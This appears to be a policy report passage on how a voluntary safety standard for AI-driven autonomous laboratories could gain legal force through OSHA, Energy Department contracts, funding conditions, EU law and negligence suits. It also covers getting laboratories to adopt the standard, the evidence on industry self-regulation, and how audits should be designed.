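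OSHA's limits on chemicals in workplace air show how long a weak edition of a standard can stay in force. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a scientific association, publishes the concentrations it believes nearly all workers can breathe daily without harm. OSHA traces most of its limits to ACGIH's 1968 list. A rule for government contractors had already adopted that list, and the 1970 law that created OSHA let the agency take over existing federal standards. ELR's *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992) explains that OSHA could do so without a public hearing or comment. But in OSHRC's *Senco Products, Inc*, the commission that hears appeals against OSHA's citations found that the rule of May 29, 1971 used the 1970 list.

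OSHA tried to update its exposure limits for air contaminants in 1989. According to OSHA's *Air Contaminants* (1993), the agency considered 428 substances, lowered the limits for 212 and set limits for 164 that had none. It left 51 unchanged and raised one. H2O's casebook chapter *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* notes that the new limits again drew on ACGIH's work. Industry groups sued because they thought OSHA had gone too far on some substances, and the union federation AFL-CIO sued too. In July 1992, a federal appeals court struck down the whole update because OSHA had not supported it with substantial evidence. OSHA stopped enforcing the new limits in March 1993 and went back to the old ones. In the table it published that year, the hydrogen fluoride limit of 3 parts per million is still labeled with the number of a 1969 standard.

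OSHA calls many of its own limits "outdated and inadequate for ensuring protection of worker health". Since 1970, it has issued full standards with new limits for only 16 substances or groups of substances. ACGIH has never wanted its values to be law, because it considers only health when it sets them and thinks a regulator should also consider cost and feasibility.

OSHA adopted the 1971 limits quickly because Congress had given it a shortcut. Changing them was very slow because that shortcut was no longer available. Even deleting an old reference can take most of a year. In November 2004, OSHA used a fast procedure to remove references to outdated industry standards. It received five comments and judged one significantly adverse, so it had to withdraw the fast version (OSHA, 2005). It issued the ordinary rule in September 2005.

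A standard for autonomous laboratories would age faster than a list of chemicals. If OSHA had incorporated test plans for planners in 2024, laboratories might still be using them to test models the committee never had in mind. The committee should therefore mark the clauses it considers suitable for law. The requirement that a separate device turn off the heater before the vessel reaches its maximum temperature would still make sense in 30 years. The 60 percent limit on heat release might not, and the annex on approving planners almost certainly would not.

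### Free access to standards that have become law

Laboratories may have to pay to read standards that have become law, because many standards developers charge for their texts. The nonprofit Public.Resource.Org posted hundreds of standards that governments had incorporated into law. Three developers, ASTM, NFPA and ASHRAE (a society of heating and cooling engineers), sued it for copyright infringement. A trial court at first ordered the nonprofit to take down the disputed standards. In 2023, the D.C. Circuit upheld a later decision that noncommercial posting of such standards is fair use, which needs no permission from the copyright holder (*American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc.*).

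A second appeals court went further in April 2026, letting UpCodes, a for-profit company, keep posting building standards that have become law while ASTM's case against it continues. Anyone with a free account can read the standards, and UpCodes sells extra tools to subscribers. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the court thought UpCodes would probably win on fair use but had too little information to judge how much money ASTM was losing. ASTM had already updated nine of the ten standards in dispute, and the site showed only the older editions that the law named.

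Those ten standards had become law indirectly. The International Building Code cited them, and Philadelphia and other places adopted the code. A laboratory standard could become law the same way if a fire code cited it, perhaps without local officials having read it. The court also allowed UpCodes to copy the non-mandatory parts because they can help people understand the mandatory ones. A committee should expect its explanatory notes and examples to end up online as well.

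Lawyers at Mass Law Blog think the courts have underestimated the economic damage to standards developers. Congress is considering a compromise, the Pro Codes Act, which senators reintroduced in March 2026. It would let developers keep their copyright in standards that become law if anyone can read them free on a public website (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Cornyn, colleagues introduce Pro Codes Act*, 2026). Developers disagree about the bill. Pauley, testifying for NFPA, supports it because it would protect the income that pays for new codes. ASME (2026) told a House committee that the bill would force nonprofit organizations to give away their work.

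A society that raises the money in advance and publishes its standard free has little at stake in this dispute. Its biosecurity tests would still be a problem, because a regulator could hardly bind laboratories to tests they are not allowed to see. The law would have to require laboratories to pass a test run by an approved body.

### How ISA-84 became accepted engineering practice

Chemical engineers took a different approach, which gave their advice legal weight while still allowing it to change. In the 1980s and early 1990s, chemical plants were replacing electrical and pneumatic controls with computers. *Guidelines for Safe Automation of Chemical Processes*, published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) in 1993, warned that automation reduces operators' errors but introduces new kinds of error in design and maintenance. It recommended independent layers of safety,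 so that one fault would not defeat them all.

The book was a guideline that no plant had to follow. Meanwhile, the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional society that also develops standards, had a committee working on safety instrumented systems, which are interlocks that use sensors, logic and devices such as valves to bring a process to a safe state. *Understanding ISA-84 and Functional Safety in the Process Industries*, by Johnson, Dunn and Maggioli, describes the chemical engineers' book as a key reference for the committee, especially on analyzing risk. The committee had reason to hurry because OSHA had issued its process safety rule in February 1992. The committee first used a faster procedure to publish a short standard on identifying emergency shutdown systems, then finished the main standard, S84.01, in 1996.

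OSHA's process safety rule covers plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. It requires employers to document that their equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP), but it does not tell them how to build an interlock. In 1992, a plant manager had to work out which practices OSHA would accept.

In November 1999, ISA asked OSHA whether S84.01 counted as good engineering practice. OSHA (2000) replied four and a half months later that it did. An employer who documented its use of the standard, met all the standard's requirements and met the related parts of the process safety rule would be in compliance for its interlocks. But OSHA refused to treat S84.01 as the only benchmark, so a company with another sound method could keep using that method. Employers still had to decide whether a process needed an interlock, because the standard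 did not cover that question.

OSHA had influenced the text before accepting it. Summers (2005), in *ANSI/ISA standard affects existing SISs*, reports that OSHA asked for a "grandfather clause" when it reviewed the 1996 standard. The clause does not require owners to rebuild older systems, but they must determine and document that those systems operate safely. The requirements for training, testing and change control still apply to old equipment. Autonomous laboratories will need a similar clause because many were running before any standard existed.

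In April 2004, an explosion at Formosa Plastics in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers. OSHA afterward cited the company under the agency's own rule for failing to document good practice. According to Summers, the citation named S84.01, a voluntary standard, as an example of good practice. The company had done no maintenance, inspection or testing on certain control computers and had not controlled access to them.

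By then, ISA was replacing S84.01 with a version of the international standard IEC 61511, which ISA members had helped write. Control's *OSHA endorses ISA-84 standards* quotes a second OSHA letter that accepted the new edition. OSHA did not have to amend its process safety rule to accept either edition. If OSHA had been able to replace its 1968 exposure limits by letter too, they would be much better today.

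The ISA history also provides some of the missing evidence about cost. Johnson and colleagues write that complying with the international standard typically adds little to the cost of a new project, while existing systems need extra engineering and, in most cases, new hardware. They give no figures and helped to write the standard, but they know the work. Their account supports requiring independent interlocks before many more laboratories are built.

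### What OSHA looks for in the wording

In *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (2016), OSHA told its inspectors to presume a violation if a company departs from an applicable "shall" in a standard it has chosen, although the company can explain why its own approach is sound. Inspectors make no such presumption about a "should". Replacing one word with the other to win a committee vote may therefore change what an inspector does after an accident.

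Under the same guidance, companies do not have to upgrade existing equipment to meet a new edition unless the text says it is retroactive, so the standard should state which changes apply to laboratories already in operation. Requirements belong in a "normative" annex, since OSHA treats "informative" annexes mainly as background. The guidance also advises companies to be careful about picking single clauses from several standards, because each committee designs its requirements to work together. A laboratory that took its alarm limits from one document and its response times from another could have an alarm that comes too late.

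OSHA says non-consensus documents can count as good practice if people in the industry widely accept them, and gives the Chlorine Institute's pamphlets as an example. The American Chemical Society's guideline could qualify in the same way before it became a standard.

Most laboratories hold too little material for the process safety rule itself to apply. The rule covers listed chemicals above set quantities, and flammable gas or liquid in amounts of 10,000 pounds or more in one place. The imagined university laboratory, with 1 kilogram in its flask, is far below that amount. A large automated plant attached to a research center might be covered.

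### The general duty clause

OSHA can cite smaller laboratories under the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA must show that such a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognized it, and that a feasible remedy was available. Showing that the laboratory did not follow a voluntary standard is not enough.

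A published standard makes much of this easier to prove. If the imagined laboratory's reactor had no independent cutoff and burned a student, OSHA could use the standard to show both that people in the field knew temperature sensors slip and that a relay would have solved the problem. The university would have trouble calling the hazard unknown even if it had never adopted the standard.

In its letter to ISA, OSHA warned that employers not covered by the process safety rule might violate the general duty clause if their interlocks did not conform to S84.01 and the resulting hazards could seriously harm employees. ISA wrote the standard for process industries, so a university could argue that it does not apply to a flask in a fume hood. A standard that named autonomous laboratories in its scope would remove that argument.

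Federal OSHA does not cover employees of state universities, who have this protection only if their state runs its own approved program. Texas was not among the 25 states and territories OSHA listed in 1993 as having one, and it still has none, so Texas Tech is outside OSHA's authority. Graduate students may also lack protection if they do not count as employees. State programs can be stricter than the federal one. Some states kept enforcing the 1989 exposure limits after those limits no longer applied federally, and OSHA describes California's current list of limits as the most extensive of any state with an approved program.

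### Department of Energy laboratories

Contractors run most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, including Lawrence Berkeley, where the A-Lab is. The department's own safety rule, 10 CFR 851, covers their workers. Each contractor must write a safety and health program, get the department to approve it, and follow it. If a contractor breaks the rule, the department can fine it or cut its fee.

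The rule names several voluntary standards, including Z136.1 on lasers. It also requires contractors to use a named edition of ACGIH's exposure limits wherever these are stricter than OSHA's. A worker at a national laboratory may therefore have better legal protection from a chemical than someone doing the same job at a private university. The named edition is decades newer than the 1968 list, but it too will stay in force until the department amends the rule.

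A contractor can adopt a new standard without waiting for an amendment by putting it in its safety program. Once the department approves the program, the contractor's commitment to follow the standard is enforceable. This may be the quickest way to make requirements for autonomous laboratories binding anywhere in the United States. The four laboratories leading the department's 2026 automation projects would be good places to start, since the department already expects safety practices from those projects.

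The weakness is that a careful contractor takes on more risk than a careless one. A contractor that promises to test every interlock monthly breaks its own program if it misses a month, while one that promised yearly tests does not. OSHA's guidance creates a similar problem for companies whose internal rules are stricter than the published standards. The department could reduce the problem for contractors by asking all laboratories with autonomous equipment to adopt the same text.

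### From Asilomar to the NIH Guidelines

Biologists' rules for recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, became binding through research funding. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into bacteria that can live in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues worried about the bacteria escaping. Others raised similar concerns at a 1973 conference, and in July 1974 a group led by Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and consider guidelines.

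About 140 people, mostly molecular biologists but also some lawyers, officials and journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, but they wanted to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The precautions included physical ones, such as safety cabinets and controlled airflow, and the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

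Nobody at the meeting had legal power over another laboratory. NIH gave the recommendations force by turning them into detailed guidelines in June 1976 and making them a condition of its grants. Today, an institution that receives NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA must apply the NIH Guidelines to all such research on its premises, including projects that NIH does not fund. It must also have a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside the institution. NIH can suspend, limit or end funding if the institution does not comply.

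NIH has used its control over funding to enforce its guidelines on recombinant DNA research. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave patients in Israel and Italy cells he had treated with recombinant DNA, without the approval he needed at home. NIH cut some of his funding. The guidelines also proved easy to change. NIH relaxed them repeatedly from 1978, without an act of Congress, as evidence accumulated that many early fears were exaggerated.

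*Safe-SDL* treats the biosafety levels that grew out of this work as a precedent for autonomous laboratories. The comparison is useful but limited, because a single funder supported much of the relevant research in 1975, while autonomous laboratories get money from several federal agencies, universities and investors. Companies such as Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs could ignore a condition on federal grants. The same gap existed in the 1970s, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, closed it locally in 1977 with an ordinance that applied the NIH rules to everyone in the city, including companies.

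Funding conditions can also disappear quickly. In 2025, for example, an executive order required officials to replace the 2024 screening framework for DNA suppliers. A society that relies on funding conditions should ask several funders to adopt the same one, so that a single policy change does not end it.

The Asilomar participants concentrated on accidents and set aside biological weapons and wider ethical questions. Current American rules have a related gap. Smith and colleagues point out that a facility with no regulated material on site falls outside the existing biosecurity frameworks, regardless of what it could make.

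### Harmonized standards and research exclusions in Europe

EU product laws set broad safety requirements and leave much of the detail to harmonized standards. The European Commission asks one of three recognized European standards organizations to write a standard, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A product built to the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer may use another method but has to show that it meets those requirements.

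Laboratories benefit when they buy equipment, because a university buying a robot arm, for example, can rely partly on the manufacturer's declaration that the arm meets EU law. An American society cannot write a harmonized standard itself, but a European organization could adopt an ISO standard based on the society's text. Public access to harmonized standards is also disputed. In March 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had to disclose harmonized standards on toy safety because such standards form part of EU law.

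Under the new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 20, 2027, an outside body must assess a safety component before sale if the component uses machine learning and its behavior can evolve. A simple relay that cuts off a heater does not need this assessment. Neither does a planner, provided that no safety function depends on it, which is another good reason to keep planners and interlocks separate.

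But the regulation excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". The exclusion would probably apply to a rig that students build for one project and then take apart, but it would not apply to a standard robot arm from a catalog. A custom autonomous laboratory that runs for years is harder to classify. The Commission's guide to the older machinery law, which has the same exclusion, limits it to equipment that goes out of use when its research project ends. On that reading, the regulation covers a permanent autonomous laboratory, and a university that links several machines into one system could have a manufacturer's duties, which many universities may not expect.

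The EU AI Act also excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A planner that a university trains only to choose its own experiments would fall outside the act. If a chemist uses a general-purpose model as a planner, the model's developer still has the duties that the act sets for such models, but those duties would not include checking that a particular flask has enough cooling.

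European employers must assess risks to their workers and provide safe equipment, even if product law excludes a machine or model. These duties are general, like the one in the American general duty clause. Safety officers could use a voluntary standard to decide what a reasonable risk assessment for an overnight autonomous run should contain.

### The standard of care in negligence suits

A court can give a standard weight even if no regulator has adopted it. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A lawyer for an injured visitor could use the standard to argue that a reasonable laboratory would have fitted an independent cutoff. The laboratory could cite its compliance in its defense. In either case, the judge or jury usually treats the standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires and can reach a different conclusion. If a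 state has made the standard law, breaking it may count as negligence in itself.

Following common practice does not guarantee protection from a lawsuit. In the *T.J. Hooper* case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and most tug owners did not supply them. A federal appeals court still held the owner liable in 1932, reasoning that radios were available and cheap and that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A laboratory that left out an inexpensive relay because few others had one could be held liable for the same reason.

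This route applies to both private companies and public universities, though some states limit suits against their own institutions. It excludes many of the people most at risk, because workers' compensation laws generally pay injured employees without proof of fault but bar them from suing their employer. Most suits would therefore come from visitors, outside contractors and students who are not employees. The society that wrote the standard may also be sued, as the blood bank association was.

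### What the law leaves to voluntary rules in late 2026

The United States has no known binding rule written specifically for autonomous laboratories. No 2026 amendment to OSHA's Laboratory Standard or to the Department of Energy's safety rule is known to address them. General rules on chemicals, electricity and employers' duties still apply.

Smith and colleagues describe American oversight of automated biology as a patchwork of statutes, agency regulations, funding conditions and voluntary guidance. They found no US framework that specifically addresses what an attacker could do by taking control of an automated biological laboratory's machines. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues likewise write that existing policy does not address the potential misuse of capable AI models combined with remotely accessible laboratories.

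The federal government is funding autonomous laboratories faster than it is writing rules for them. The Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up science with AI, has put robotic laboratories and autonomous experiments at the center of US science strategy, according to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues. The November 2025 executive order that launched the program directed the Department of Energy to review robotic laboratories and the technical and operational standards they need. The review gives a professional society an opening to offer its standard, but the order itself sets no safety requirements for reactors or robot arms.

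The frontier-AI bills now before Congress mainly cover companies that develop the most advanced models. They could affect which AI planners a laboratory can rent and what testing those planners have had, but they would not require the laboratory to install an interlock, limit unattended work or tell an on-call student whether the room is safe.

### Whether standards help or delay binding rules

Regulators rarely have the staff to write detailed requirements for every kind of machine. OSHA reminded ISA in 2000 that it had decided against incorporating all consensus codes and standards when it issued its process safety rule. Instead, it set the duty and left the details to engineers. Pauley adds that private funding saves taxpayers the cost of developing codes. NFPA earns money from its codes, so it has an interest in this argument, but the ISA history supports the main point. OSHA could name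 a specific practice after the Formosa explosion because engineers had already agreed on one.

Critics of voluntary standards can point to recombinant DNA. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered several bills that would have extended binding rules to private companies, but none passed. Scientists lobbied against them, and the NIH Guidelines made legislation seem less urgent. Whether this harmed the public is debatable, since the feared accidents did not happen. Voluntary screening by DNA suppliers is a more worrying example, because about 20 years after it began, companies can still choose not to take part.

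A weak standard may also limit what employers do and what the law requires. An employer that has met every clause will reasonably ask why it should do more, and a legislator may copy the text because nothing else is available. A professional body can lose control of its recommendations this way, as ACGIH did.

For autonomous laboratories, the case for writing a voluntary standard is stronger now because no detailed binding rule is close enough to adoption for the standard to displace it. That could change within a year or two if a serious accident happens. The society should say in the foreword that the standard is no reason to postpone regulation, and should invite OSHA and the Department of Energy to help draft it. After publishing the first edition, the society could ask a national laboratory to include the text in its safety program and ask OSHA how it would treat the standard under the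 general duty clause. Regulators should not incorporate the standard by reference until laboratories have used the requirements and the committee has corrected them at least once, and should then incorporate only the core requirements that are stable.

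## Getting laboratories to adopt the standard and measuring its effect

In 1963, the American Chemical Society set up a safety committee because hazards that chemists already understood were still injuring their colleagues. Howard Fawcett, an early safety campaigner at the society, complained that each serious injury led to calls to spread "previously ignored knowledge", according to *Chemical Safety Ecosystem of the American Chemical Society*. Laboratories could likewise ignore a standard for autonomous equipment. The law will require only some laboratories to follow it, so the society that writes it needs help from people who control money, equipment, publication or jobs.

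### Cost, authority and custom equipment

Adopting the standard would probably cost more in staff time than in equipment. In the imagined university laboratory, a second temperature sensor, a relay and a few switches might cost $5,000. Writing the operational design domain, doing the heat calculations, testing the interlocks and running drills might take 25 working days in the first year and 12 in each later year. At $400 a day, that time would cost $10,000 in the first year and $4,800 in each later year. These are guesses, and a society should replace them with figures from laboratories that try its guideline.

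Many research groups would start with few written procedures. Kimberly Jeskie, who led the American Chemical Society's task force on hazards, said that standard operating procedures are much less common in research laboratories, particularly academic ones, than in manufacturing, according to *American Chemical Society issues guidelines* (2013). The people who write the procedures also leave, and high staff turnover weakens safety culture unless training is continuous, according to Gaulin's summary of the society's 2026 report on laboratory safety, *New ACS Laboratory Safety Report Raises Expectations for Research and Academic Labs*.

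Funders can help most with cost, by letting applicants budget for interlocks and testing days. They could then ask for the test results in the yearly progress report. The US National Science Foundation has a program to build a network of programmable cloud laboratories, which Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe as linked by shared data and AI standards. Adding a safety standard to that program would be easier than persuading each university separately.

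Authority is a harder problem than cost. A university safety officer can write to a professor about a dangerous experiment but may be unable to stop it. Sigmann's *Communicating Safety Information* reports that after the Texas Tech explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board found no policy at any level of the university that would have prompted a student to ask the supervising professor about an experiment. Fisher Scientific's *Evolution of Laboratory Safety* adds that the board blamed organizational hierarchies and financial incentives, among other things, for the lack of hazard guidelines in academic laboratories. That account is second-hand and comes from a company that sells laboratory supplies, but it is plausible because professors bring in grants while a safety office costs money.

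According to Gaulin, the society's 2026 report found that serious accidents still occur in academic, government and industrial laboratories that follow the same baseline regulations, and that leadership, training and reporting differ widely between them.

Autonomous equipment could give safety staff more influence than they have over ordinary benches. *Safe-SDL* proposes that scientists take responsibility for the research plan, safety engineers and compliance officers for the operating limits, and equipment suppliers for making sure the hardware stays within those limits. A university could go a little further and let its safety office grant or withdraw permission for unattended runs. A group that skipped the monthly interlock test would then lose overnight operation until someone did the test. The safety office could impose this small penalty immediately, without closing the laboratory.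 The university's president or provost would have to give the office this power and decide who hears complaints about it.

Custom equipment also makes adoption difficult, because a group that built its own gripper has no manufacturer to ask for a certificate. Performance clauses help because an inspector can test the gripper regardless of who made it. For equipment that laboratories buy, they can start with the purchase contract, which could require every heater to have a cutoff that works without the planner and every door to signal whether it is open. A group of universities ordering 50 robot arms has much more influence over the maker than a professor who wants one.

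### Competition, secrecy and national differences

Companies that compete to discover materials have a reason to skip anything that stops their machines. A company that loses two nights a month to safety tests may worry about falling behind a rival that loses none. Grant conditions don't apply to companies that rely on private investors, but insurers and business partners might require them to follow the standard.

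An insurer could refuse to cover fires in a laboratory without independent cutoffs, much as insurers' inspectors once helped to enforce the boiler code. No known published study shows that insurance terms have made autonomous laboratories safer. Insurers would also struggle to calculate a fair discount because so few accidents have been recorded, and some large universities insure themselves.

Federal partnerships may get laboratories to adopt the standard sooner. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that the Genesis Mission, the national program for AI in science, has enlisted two dozen industrial partners, including startups that build autonomous laboratories. The Department of Energy could ask those partners to meet the standard in any joint project. A drug company that sends samples to a cloud laboratory could ask for the same in its contract.

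Accidents can stay secret even when lawyers and trade secrets are not involved. In the society's report, Gaulin describes a university case in which several researchers had fires with the same reagent, lithium aluminum hydride. None of them reported a near miss, so supervisors and safety officers did not hear about the fires, and the dangerous practice continued.

Outside investigators have helped make laboratory accidents public. In June 2026, a Texas Tech chemist wrote in a mailing-list post on the laboratory safety site ILPI that academic safety would not have changed as much over the past 15 years without the Chemical Safety Board and the American Chemical Society. The chemist also mentioned efforts to close the board. This is one person's view, but a society should not assume a federal investigator will always be available to explain an accident.

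Differences between countries can weaken a program even when they all use the same name for it, as with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety and environmental program. *Voluntary Codes* reports that in many countries, companies could belong to the national chemical association without joining the program, and that some national versions were less rigorous than Canada's. Autonomous laboratories also have unequal resources. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues point out that European laboratories have modest computing power on site and lack fast connections to the large computing centers, and that the most widely used proprietary AI models may not be available in every region. A standard that required a constant connection to one company's model would exclude some laboratories for reasons unrelated to safety.

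*Safe-SDL* also warns that laboratories might move risky work to wherever the rules are weakest. Journals can help prevent this because they can ask authors in every country the same questions.

| Obstacle | Lever | Who holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and staff time | Budget lines for interlocks and testing | Funders | The money ends with the grant |
| Weak authority of safety staff | Control over permission for unattended runs | University leaders and safety offices | Professors may win exceptions |
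| Constant turnover | Safety training in approved degree programs | Accreditors, including the American Chemical Society | Covers teaching more than research |
| Custom-built equipment | Safety terms in purchase contracts | Buyers, preferably in groups | Does not cover homemade parts |
| Competition between companies | Conditions in insurance policies and partnerships | Insurers, customers, federal agencies | Insurers have little accident data |
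| Secrecy about accidents | Anonymous reporting; safety statements in papers | Professional societies and journals | Misses companies that publish little |
| Differences between countries | The same questions for all authors and grant partners | Journals and international funders | Cannot change local law or resources |

### What chemistry journals require

Journals can influence academic laboratories because researchers need to publish, but for a long time few used that influence to promote safety. In 2016, Grabowski and Goode examined the author guidelines of 726 chemistry journals from 28 publishers. Sigmann reports that only 8 percent of the guidelines, from about 58 journals, used any of the words "caution", "hazard", "safety" or "danger".

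The American Chemical Society introduced a safety policy for its journals the same year. Sigmann lists what several publishers required by 2018 or 2019. The society's *Journal of Organic Chemistry* said authors "must" emphasize unexpected, new or significant hazards, while Wiley's *European Journal of Organic Chemistry* said they "should". The Royal Society of Chemistry required authors to point out hazards very clearly and to cite relevant safety precautions or "standard codes of practice". The *Journal of Chemical Education*, which had asked for safety information for many years, required a separate hazards section for laboratory experiments and refused papers that used kitchen microwave ovens.

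No repeat of the 2016 survey is known, so it is unclear how much the 8 percent figure has risen. The survey's keyword count was also limited, because a journal can use the word "safety" in a vague sentence about ethics, and a careful author can describe a hazard without being told to.

The newer policies mostly cover the chemistry in a paper, not how the laboratory operates. An author could warn readers that a reaction gives off heat without mentioning that a planner ran it at three in the morning. Journals could add a short requirement for autonomous work:

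> Authors who used an autonomous laboratory shall name the edition of the safety standard it followed, or state that it followed none. They shall describe any event in which an interlock stopped the work.

The Royal Society of Chemistry's wording nearly covers this already, because a published standard would be a code of practice that authors could cite. But authors may ignore the request. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that journals' rules on disclosing AI-assisted writing have done little to reduce undisclosed use. Editors should therefore ask for evidence reviewers can check, such as the interlock log for the experiments in the paper.

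### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

Studies of Responsible Care show what can happen when a voluntary program has no outside checks. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade association, created the program in 1989 after the disaster at Bhopal and other accidents had damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. They set their own targets and graded their own progress every year. For the first decade, the association did not require outside verification of the grades and expelled no members for failing.

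In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to join the program. After joining, members improved no faster than other firms, and in some calculations more slowly.

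King and Lenox were cautious about members' slower improvement. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm with itself over time, although that test could detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half, so the program's members were not getting worse in absolute terms.

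Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later tried harder to separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, they studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. One of their methods relied on firms that had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and so had not joined because of it. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program, while pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year.

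The same researchers found the opposite for accidents, which are much closer to what a laboratory safety standard is meant to prevent. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms. In the main estimate, membership cut accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 percent. When the researchers matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants. It is encouraging that both estimates show a reduction, but they differ more than fourfold and both methods are reasonable, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

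Companies may have treated accidents and pollution differently because an explosion wrecks the owner's plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Laboratories have a similar reason to care about fires. But *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, covers accidents that caused at least one death or three hospitalizations, and most accidents in a laboratory with one person on call would fall below that threshold.

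Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which let researchers test whether audits help. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared participating facilities with others before and after the change, using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined emissions from 821 plants over the same years and also found no discernible effect.

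These results are evidence against the common assumption that an outside audit will fix a weak program. They do not prove that audits are useless, because serious accidents are rare and a study of this size could miss a modest improvement. An auditor also can do little with requirements that let each company choose its own targets.

### OHSAS 18001 and the problem of selection

OHSAS 18001, the international standard for managing health and safety at work on which ISO 45001 is based, required organizations to have certain processes and procedures but set no maximum number of injuries. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined records from some of the world's largest certification bodies for 1995 to 2016 with official American injury data. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable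 ones. Certification then reduced injury and illness cases by a further 20 percent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24 percent.

A selection effect occurs when the organizations that join a program already differ from the rest. It made certified workplaces look better than certification alone would explain, but it made Responsible Care members look worse because dirtier firms joined more often. If certified laboratories have four injuries per 100 workers and other laboratories have eight, certification appears to halve injuries. But if the certified laboratories had five before they joined, and the others had eight throughout, the real reduction is from five to four, or 20 percent.

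Viswanathan and colleagues matched each certified workplace with similar uncertified ones, then compared how injuries changed in both groups over time. This removes the effect of lasting differences between the groups, but not of changes that coincide with certification. For example, a company might seek certification in the same year that it hires a better safety manager, and the manager could be the real cause of the improvement.

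Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 manufacturers listed on American stock exchanges. Safety, sales growth, labor productivity and profitability improved after certification. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning a problem in one part quickly affects the next. That description fits a laboratory where a robot arm, a reactor and a planner depend on one another.

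### How well the findings apply to research laboratories

None of these studies covered an autonomous laboratory. A chemical plant may make the same product for years, so its staff can perfect one procedure, while an autonomous laboratory's planner may change the procedure every hour. University safety officers may also lack the authority that factory managers have to order changes, and graduate students who have learned the rules leave when they finish their degrees. These differences suggest that management procedures would produce a smaller reduction in a university than the 20 percent found under OHSAS 18001.

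The standard's technical clauses have better prospects. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a review of 100 studies, found that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches. These are physical changes that remove or contain a hazard, such as a guard on a saw or a relay on a heater. They keep working after the student who installed them has left. The review also found moderate to strong effects from programs that combined several measures, including some at the organizational level, so the standard should keep its drills and records too.

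A committee with limited time should therefore first persuade laboratories to install and test interlocks. A small group that can meet only part of the standard in its first year will benefit more from a tested heater cutoff than from a complete safety manual.

### Designing the audit

The standard needs an audit that tests whether the machines are safe, because a laboratory with excellent paperwork can still have a broken relay. The auditor should personally unplug a sensor, submit a forbidden plan and start a drill. Relying on the laboratory's account of its own tests would repeat a weakness of the early Responsible Care program.

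Andrew King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that successful programs have outside pressure from campaigners or a possible regulator, clear and impartial checks, and a forum for changing the rules. He and Lenox had earlier contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Nuclear power companies were also few and faced less competition, so their example overstates how well self-regulation would work in other industries.

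Auditing every laboratory every year would be too expensive at first. If two auditors spend two days at a laboratory and each costs $1,500 a day, the visit costs $6,000. Auditing 100 laboratories would cost $600,000 a year. The sponsors could instead require every laboratory to test itself, and they could send auditors to a randomly chosen fifth. The audits would then cost $120,000 a year, or $1,200 per laboratory if all 100 shared the bill. Laboratories that run dangerous reactions overnight should have a higher chance of a visit.

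The laboratory should not choose or pay its auditor directly, since an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. A shared fund could pay instead. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit the penalties that companies in an industry can impose on one another, so an independent body should decide what happens when a laboratory fails. The laboratory could have 60 days to repair a fault and repeat the test, but it should stop unattended operation the same day if the fault might kill someone. If it failed the repeat test, the body would remove it from a public list of certified laboratories, which funders and customers could check.

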